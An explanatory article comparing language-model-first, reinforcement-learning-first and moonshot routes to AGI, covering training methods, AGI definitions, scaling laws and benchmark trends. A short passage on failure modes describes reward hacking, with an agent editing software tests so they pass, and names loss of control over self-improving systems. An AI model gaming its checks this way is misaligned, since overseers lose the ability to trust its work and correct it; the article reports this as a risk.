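# Three Routes to AGI: Language Models First, Reinforcement Learning First, and Moonshots

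## What the three routes are and what would count as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of cognitive work a person can do, rather than a single task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build one within a decade, but researchers disagree about how. Some favor an LLM-first route, which starts from large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude that learn from human writing, and adds whatever they still lack. Others favor a reinforcement learning (RL-first) route because they think a general intelligence has to learn mainly from the results of its own actions, as an animal does. A third, more scattered group bets on moonshots, which are designs that resemble neither.

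### How the machines learn

Most of this work uses neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words. The input passes through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer, and the weights determine which answer a given input produces. Training means finding good weights. The training procedure runs an example through the network, scores the output, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would have improved the score, shifts each weight a little in the better direction, and repeats with the next example. Much of the disagreement between advocates of the three routes is about where the score should come from.

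A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model is scored on how well it predicts text that people have already written. Suppose it has seen all but the last word of "She put the kettle on the stove" and gives "stove" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the model had been certain of "stove", the penalty would have been zero. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability to, say, 0.25, which lowers the penalty to about 1.4, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, and every token provides a correction. To keep lowering the penalty, the model has to learn grammar, then facts, then some of the reasoning that went into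 the text.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner, or agent, acts and receives a number, the reward, from its surroundings instead of an answer key. Training makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. Suppose an agent in a maze gets 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. At first it wanders and rarely gets out. When it reaches the exit by luck, training raises the probability of the turns it took. Because nobody has shown it the way, it may find a shorter path than any the maze's builder knew. The drawback is that the agent learns almost nothing from a run that ends without reward.

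The same method works on a language model. For example, a model might write eight attempts at the problem 17 × 24, and a program would check each answer against 408. If three are right, the average reward is 3/8, so each right attempt beats the average by 0.625 and each wrong one falls short by 0.375. One common form of training then makes the tokens of each attempt more or less likely in proportion to those differences. This is RL with verifiable rewards. The starting point matters because a network with random weights would practically never write "408", so all eight attempts would score zero and training would have nothing to strengthen. Pretraining makes the right answer likely enough that some attempts can succeed.

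### Three routes, and other ways to cut the field

Two questions sort the plans: what do the builders build first, and where does the system's knowledge come from?

LLM-first builders begin with a large model trained on human-made data, then add reinforcement learning, tools, memory and autonomy. Most of the system's knowledge comes from people, at least at first. RL-first builders begin with an agent in an environment and want it to learn from the results of its actions, with little or no human data. Moonshots have no common starting point or source of knowledge. Each is a bet on a design other than a scaled language model or a familiar kind of reinforcement learner, with a low or unknown chance of success and a large potential benefit. One moonshot, for example, trains a network on video to predict how a scene will develop, so that the machine has a world model (the part of a system that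 predicts what will happen next, including as a result of its own actions) before it has any language.

This three-way division is not standard. Chaubard's *Shots on Goal* lists twelve approaches and names most of them after a researcher. Two are LLM-first: scaling up next-token prediction, and a variant that exploits tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. One is clearly RL-first, the view of Richard Sutton, David Silver and others that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment will develop the other abilities of intelligence as a result. The remaining nine would mostly count as moonshots. They include learning rules modelled on the brain, search for short programs, and the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement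 learner, is hard to place because it is RL-first by design but no computer can run it. The moonshot category covers whatever the other two routes leave out, so its members have very little in common and few general statements hold for all of them.

After the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Chaubard declared the first path on the list "dead". That was fair in one sense, since the leading companies no longer rely on next-token prediction alone, but the models that grew out of it are hard to classify under any scheme. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the current recipe as pretraining a large transformer (the standard network design for text) on human data, then fine-tuning it in several stages, after which the weights stay frozen. According to the report, the later stages, often made up of synthetic RL tasks, have begun over the past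 year to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

Judged by how their training computation is divided, today's frontier models are hybrids. They are still LLM-first, because the reinforcement learning starts from a network already trained on human text. Without that start, it would be in the same position as the random network trying to multiply. By this test, even a system that spent nine-tenths of its computation on RL would be LLM-first. Someone who cares more about how the computation is divided would classify systems differently, and the difference is about more than terminology. Starting from human data may limit what a system can learn later, in which case the hybrids have that limit however much RL they get. But if it only saves the agent years of aimless exploration, the RL-first camp is giving up a large advantage for nothing.

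Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up, paradigm shifts (changes in the basic approach a field shares), groups of agents that are more capable than any single member, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. The last two could follow any of the three routes to AGI, since an AGI built by any of them could work in a group or help design its successor.

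The two schemes do differ on paradigms. Genewein and colleagues separate evolutions of the current recipe, such as much longer memory or continual learning (changing the weights while the system is in use, without losing what it already knew), from true paradigm shifts. Their examples of possible shifts include brain-like hardware, explicit world models and RL-based pretraining. This groups the RL-first route with the moonshots and leaves open whether the current recipe can be extended far enough. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the unmodified recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, and they consider some of the evolutions necessary.

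Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. Such a society could contain parts from more than one route, and it would then be unclear which route had led to AGI.

### Where the finish line is

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had just said much the same about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra: "I do think we're there." Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought it was too early to say so, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a threshold, and the field has no generally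 accepted test for AGI. If Huang and Brockman are right, the LLM-first route reached AGI before the other two, so we have to decide what counts as AGI before we can rank the routes.

Companies mostly define AGI by what a finished system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google (2025) defined it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object that such wording doesn't specify whether the standard is the best human at each task, a random human, or an average one.

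Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define AGI in 2023 with a grid. Its axes are generality (narrow or general) and performance ("emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman"). A competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills; an expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th. The grid separates a chess engine, which is superhuman but narrow, from a chatbot that does many things passably. Genewein and colleagues use "competent" as their bar for AGI, but define it more loosely as median human level on most cognitive tasks. The two bars may differ considerably, because the median skilled programmer is much better at programming than the median human. The grid also doesn't settle which tasks count, as Fletcher and Vu Khan complain.

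*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its tasks from psychology. It divides the cognition of a well-educated adult into ten domains, following a theory that underlies many human intelligence tests, and gives each domain a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but these models are now old and their totals are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and extra skill at mathematics can't make up for that because each domain contributes at most ten points. A definition like this favors whichever route solves continual learning.

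Legg described his own scale in an interview with Hannah Fry, according to The Decoder. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire human range, including exceptional feats such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg also proposes testing a system on a broad suite of typical human tasks. If it passes them all, teams of people with full access to it would spend months searching for weak points. The search matters most because a developer can train a system to pass any fixed suite.

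Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets the bar at all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Constantin reports that the essay that launched the DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis directs with Legg and James Manyika, uses the same bar. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes another test Hassabis has proposed, the "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity. People at Google DeepMind have therefore proposed at least three different bars in under two years.

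The choice of definition affects how the three routes rank. The LLM-first route is closest to minimal AGI, since a system that has absorbed what people know and can apply it at a desk is most of the way there. The RL-first argument, that a learner which does not copy people can surpass them, is stronger on the Einstein Test, which requires a system to produce something nobody had written down. LLM-first developers can reply that their models now learn by reinforcement too. If economically valuable work includes nursing and plumbing, designs that learn from video and movement have a stronger case. Forecast dates also depend on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

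Some definitions of AGI are based on how well a system learns instead of how skilled it already is. François Chollet argued in 2019 that good performance on a task proves little about intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with enough data and tuning. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The ARC-AGI tests put that idea into practice. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The rules vary between puzzles, so memorising old ones should help little.

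ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test in which an agent enters an unfamiliar environment with no instructions in words and has to explore it, infer the goal, model how it works, and plan. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, also compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline, which exposes systems that succeed by blind trial and error. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize cautions that even saturating the test, which GPT-6 Astra has nearly done in one set-up, would not prove that a system is AGI. That seems right, because an agent could master a small environment in minutes and retain nothing of it in its weights the next day.

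The most abstract definition of this kind comes from Legg and Hutter, who in 2007 defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable tasks μ. V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can compute this score exactly. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use it only to give the idea of a continuum of intelligence some formal basis. They also point out that AIXI, the agent that maximises the score, is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure over a whole lifetime of learning, rather than with a finished model whose weights are frozen. An LLM-first system could therefore lead on every list of tasks and still be a poor learner if it needed trillions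 of words to get there.

### Four ways a route can fail

A route stalls when more computation, more data and more tinkering stop bringing it closer to the bar. The maze agent stalls if the maze is so large that it never finds the exit by chance. A language model would stall if meeting the bar required learning on the job and no change to the recipe could make that possible.

A route can also work but cost more than anyone will pay. If every equal gain takes ten times the computation of the one before, five more gains take a hundred thousand times as much. The Gödel machine is an extreme case, because its logic is sound but its search for proofs takes far too much computation to be practical. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the central question for scaling beyond AGI is whether anyone can sustain it for long enough, more than whether it would suffice. Cheaper chips and better algorithms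 can lower the cost of a route, so a high cost today is weaker evidence against it than a stall in progress would be.

Even a sound and affordable route may not matter if another route reaches AGI first. The RL-first camp could be right about how intelligence works, but a language model might reach AGI first and draw funding and researchers away from RL-first work. That language model might even go on to build the system the RL-first camp had proposed.

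The last way a route can fail is by delivering AGI that its makers cannot steer, correct or switch off. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay names loss of control over future self-improving systems as a risk. A small version of the problem already appears in reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, an agent rewarded for passing software tests can either fix the program or edit the tests. Both earn the full reward, so unless someone checks, training reinforces whichever the agent did.

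## The LLM-first route: train on human text, then add reasoning and agency

People who favor starting with language models argue that a network can't predict human writing really well without learning much of what the writers knew. They are betting that developers can add whatever is still missing to that network without starting over.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, illustrated the claim in 2023 with a detective novel in which the detective reveals the culprit's name near the end. A network that has learned only grammar can predict that a name comes next, and one that has kept track of the earlier chapters can narrow it to the cast. The network has to solve the case to give the right name a high probability. Predicting most sentences takes far less understanding, but trillions of tokens contain many proofs, bug fixes and arguments where predicting the next line depends on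 understanding the lines before it.

A network trained to predict text can learn an internal model of what the text is about, rather than only surface patterns. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and never showed it a board. They could read off which discs lay on which squares from the numbers inside the network, and when they altered those numbers, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Othello is a simple game with exact rules, so the experiment doesn't show how far this extends to models trained on ordinary writing.

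The bet on engineering rests on its track record. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2022 that a language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. A year later, GPT-4 could say what would happen to the object. *AGI, ASI, A∗I*, a collection of remarks by leading researchers, notes that when GPT-4 came out, some people thought language models needed something more, and that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since.

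The same collection shows how much LLM-first developers disagree about what is left to add. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the pace of improvement "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". Hassabis divides Google DeepMind's effort about equally between scaling and innovation and bets that AGI will need both. Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI, doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. But they all start with language models and believe that the remaining additions will be modest compared with what pretraining already provides.

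### From predicting text to doing work

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but hasn't been trained to use its knowledge to help people. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well write "Lima", but it may also continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because many web pages that contain the first question are quizzes that also contain the second.

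Instruction tuning supplies the habit. People write examples of requests with good replies, and developers continue the training on those. Next, the model writes several replies to the same request and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use the choices to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

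1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

For example, if reply 1 scores one point higher, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model can then score new replies by itself, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tried this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tuning used only tens of thousands of prompts, so it can't have taught the small model much about the world and mostly brought out what the model had learned in pretraining.

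Human preference is a poor guide to whether a long proof is correct, so developers train models on mathematics and code using RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually simple version. The company gave a pretrained model problems and rewarded correct final answers in the required format, without providing human examples of reasoning to imitate. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's average success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also became much longer, and it started to recheck its steps and abandon approaches that failed, although the training did not directly reward either habit.

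Long answers help because a transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. To multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single step, it would have to fit the whole calculation into its layers. If it writes out the partial products, each new token can build on the earlier ones, and a harder problem gets more computation. Developers can also use inference compute to make several attempts and take the most common answer. Voting over 64 attempts per problem raised the score of DeepSeek's model from 71.0% to 86.7%. This works when the wrong answers are scattered, but if most attempts make the same mistake, adding more makes the vote more likely to select it.

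To turn the model into an agent, developers put it in a loop. A program called the scaffold lists the tools the model can use. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. An agent fixing a bug might search the code for the error message, open the file, change a line, run the tests, read the results and try again if any fail. The context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) serves as working memory. For longer jobs, the agent writes notes to files and looks them up later. None of this changes the model's weights, so after a week on a project, the only new information available to the agent is in its context and notes.

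Many agents can also work together: one divides the job, others do the parts, and others check them. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that teams like this, rather than ever larger single models, are the path to AGI. Their reasoning is that one network trained on everything has to compromise between tasks that pull its weights in different directions, while a router could send each task to one of K specialists. They estimate the team's error divided by the single model's error as

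K · N^(1/D − 1/d).

N is the number of training examples, D is the number of dimensions along which the combined problem varies, and d is the same number for the most complex specialist task. Since d is much smaller than D, the ratio shrinks as N grows, but it can shrink slowly. With ten specialists, a trillion examples, D = 100 and d = 10, it is still 0.83.

The derivation also assumes that the router makes almost no mistakes and that the single model has to learn the entire D-dimensional space without exploiting any structure in it. Liao and colleagues describe real-world data as lying on much simpler surfaces inside that space, and the team's advantage over a single network that exploited this would be much smaller. The practical case for teams seems stronger than the proof. Agents can work in parallel, and a fresh agent can check work it didn't produce.

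### Why small gains in prediction matter

Of all these steps, pretraining has the most regular relation between what developers spend and what they get. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, pretraining's logarithmic penalty averaged over all tokens. N is now the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited text. The constants A and B scale those two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

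Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula, and then ten times both, gives:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
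| Loss from limited size, A/N^a | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Loss from limited text, B/D^b | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Total loss, L | 1.9367 | 1.8138 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much to reduce the loss by 0.123, or about 6%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about two years, if the money and data last.

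Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* after reconstructing the data from one of the original paper's charts. They found that the published constants fitted the data poorly and that the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. Their version keeps the general shape of the law but has E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, along with new values for A and B. With these values, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89, which is a smaller improvement than the original constants predict and leaves less room for further improvement.

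Although 6% is a small improvement for a hundredfold increase, it can reflect large gains on a few tokens, because L is an average over all tokens and most are easy. Suppose the smaller model already predicts 95 out of every 100 tokens as well as possible. The whole improvement then has to come from the other five, and each of their penalties falls by about 2.46, enough to raise the probability of a correct token from 5% to 58%. If those five tokens include the murderer's name or the key step of a proof, the larger model can do something the smaller one couldn't.

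Small gains also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving its error rate per step raises that to 61%, and doubles the number of steps it can take before its chance of success drops to one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reported a pattern that fits this. Agents at the time struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real agents notice some of their mistakes.

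The scaling law predicts a model's loss, not these abilities. Researchers have no general formula for working out what a model can do from its loss, so they have to test the finished system.

### How far the route has come

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

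METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent about six times on every task and looks for runs that passed by cheating. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. One way to write the curve is

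p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In early 2026 the horizons rose faster than people close to the measurements had expected. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

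The margin was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026) described a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot, compared with slightly more than six months in Cotra's account of 2019 to 2025.

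The pace of growth is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) calculated that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% ones.

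Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the line to months or years has to assume that no similar irregularity lies ahead.

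Since early 2025, models have closed most of the gap to full marks on exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of very difficult questions from across the academic disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, though with the help of tools, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model at the end of 2024, and *AI wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. Models have since moved on to open problems in mathematics.

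Agents have also finished software projects far longer than anything in METR's older suite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original was about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work, and that the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

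Sarma and colleagues proposed early in 2026 that forecasters with long timelines should reconsider if AI systems could complete multi-week software projects autonomously. These projects come very close. But an engineer still supervised the work, and rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do and provides a way to test it. The projects are strong evidence that agents can sustain a long effort, but weaker evidence that they could decide what to build.

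### What its builders still have to add

Agents inside AI companies finish much shorter tasks than METR's horizons suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help.

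For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's biggest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

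In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR-style extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do. Naam uses benchmark scores to estimate what METR's 80% horizon would be for the same models, and the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Success inside OpenAI falls only from 46% to 35% when task length doubles. Fitting METR's formula through those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours but an 80% horizon of around 16 minutes. Such a slow decline suggests that agents fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or missing background, and some tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80%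 overall. Naam considers the objection about impossible tasks but still sees a large and growing gap.

The ratios of 33 and 41 probably shouldn't be taken literally, then, but Naam is right about the direction. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its horizons describe what a newcomer without background knowledge could do in that time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. But OpenAI's success rate did double in seven months, while researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work.

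Reliability is also difficult to measure at the level that many jobs require. An accountant, for example, has to succeed much more often than the half of the time that a 50% horizon measures. METR found that an agent running GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who knew which tasks belonged in which group could get a lot of dependable work out of it, but usually nobody knows in advance. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

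RL with verifiable rewards doesn't cover work that no program can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check, and cautions that other fields may not have sped up as much. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same weakness appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) called the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that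 it could fully automate AI research.

Developers can try to extend the method by having people or other models grade essays, plans and research ideas. But a model can exploit a grader's opinion more easily than a mathematical check, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement, the route needs little more than what it already has. METR's results suggest that some of it does, but that judgement improves more slowly than coding scores.

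LLM agents also struggle to learn on the job. An employee who is corrected in January is usually better by June, but an agent with frozen weights depends on a person or program to add the right note to its context.

Models also still guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test and allows models to decline. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the same firm, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly,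 a rate of 59% means it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines the rest, while a rate of 4% means it gives only one or two wrong answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes much of the guessing to how developers score answers. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, which is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages −0.8. The gap between 4% and 59% among models built in broadly the same way suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing without leaving the LLM-first route.

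## The RL-first route: learn from experience, not from human data

Richard Sutton and David Silver would start with agents that learn from their own experience. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and Silver, his former student, was central to DeepMind's game-playing systems. They argue that a system trained to imitate people can't get far beyond what people have written down, while an agent that acts in the world produces new data for as long as it runs.

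### Why imitation might run out

Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers had already used, or would soon use, most of the human-written text good enough to improve a strong model. That text also leaves out every theorem and technology that nobody has discovered yet. A fixed method of generating synthetic data helps only until the model outgrows it. An agent doesn't outgrow experience in the same way, because experience can get harder as the agent gets better. For example, a chess program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

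Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs. They also cite DeepSeek's reasoning model. Both systems are good evidence that experience adds a lot to human data. But because both started with human data, they are weak evidence that an agent could do without it.

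Systems that imitate people also inherit their mistakes. In a 2026 interview, Silver imagined a language model trained in a society where everyone believes the earth is flat. It would reproduce that belief, and more text from that society wouldn't correct it. An agent that could make its own observations might find the error. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives a historical version of this argument. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People replaced each theory by testing it against the world.

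The flat-earth case is less clear if the society's writings include observations as well as conclusions. Eratosthenes estimated the size of the earth partly from a report about the midday sun in another city, and a model could in principle make a similar inference. But the model would need someone to have recorded the relevant observations, while an agent can make new ones itself.

Sutton and Khurram Javed, another former student, make a more general claim, which they call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with two of their investors, Sutton said that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. No amount of training can cover it in advance, so an agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

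Suppose an agent can store only one number, its temperature forecast. It spends alternate months in the mountains, where it is always 0°C, and on the coast, where it is always 20°C. The best fixed forecast is 10°C, which is always off by 10 degrees. If the agent keeps learning, its forecast is wrong for a few days after each move and then right for the rest of the month, although the climate never changes in either place. Sutton, Anna Koop and Silver reported a similar advantage for continued learning in computer Go in 2007.

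An agent that could store two numbers and tell where it was wouldn't need to relearn anything. A language model can do some of this through its context, because the same frozen weights produce different predictions in different situations. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent faces situations where its weights contain nothing useful.

Sutton already distrusted built-in knowledge in 2019, arguing in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that improve with more computation, such as search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken systems built on researchers' own understanding. Sutton now considers language models both a positive and a negative example, because they made excellent use of enormous computation but depend on human text, which Sutton expects to hold them back in the end. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers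 perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

### Could a single reward be enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that the abilities associated with intelligence could all arise from maximizing reward. A squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger has to recognize nuts, climb, remember where it buried its food, and keep other squirrels from stealing it. Nobody has to give it a separate goal for vision or memory, because it needs both to eat. The paper suggests that general intelligence could develop in the same way.

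The paper doesn't say how much experience this would take, so the hypothesis could be true without being useful to an engineer. Evolution produced intelligence from little more than survival and reproduction, but it took billions of years.

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. People who rate a language model's replies, by contrast, judge them before anyone has acted on them. For example, an expert can read a cake recipe and guess whether the cake will be good, or someone can bake it and report how it tastes. Both involve a human, but only the taste test can reward a strange recipe that works.

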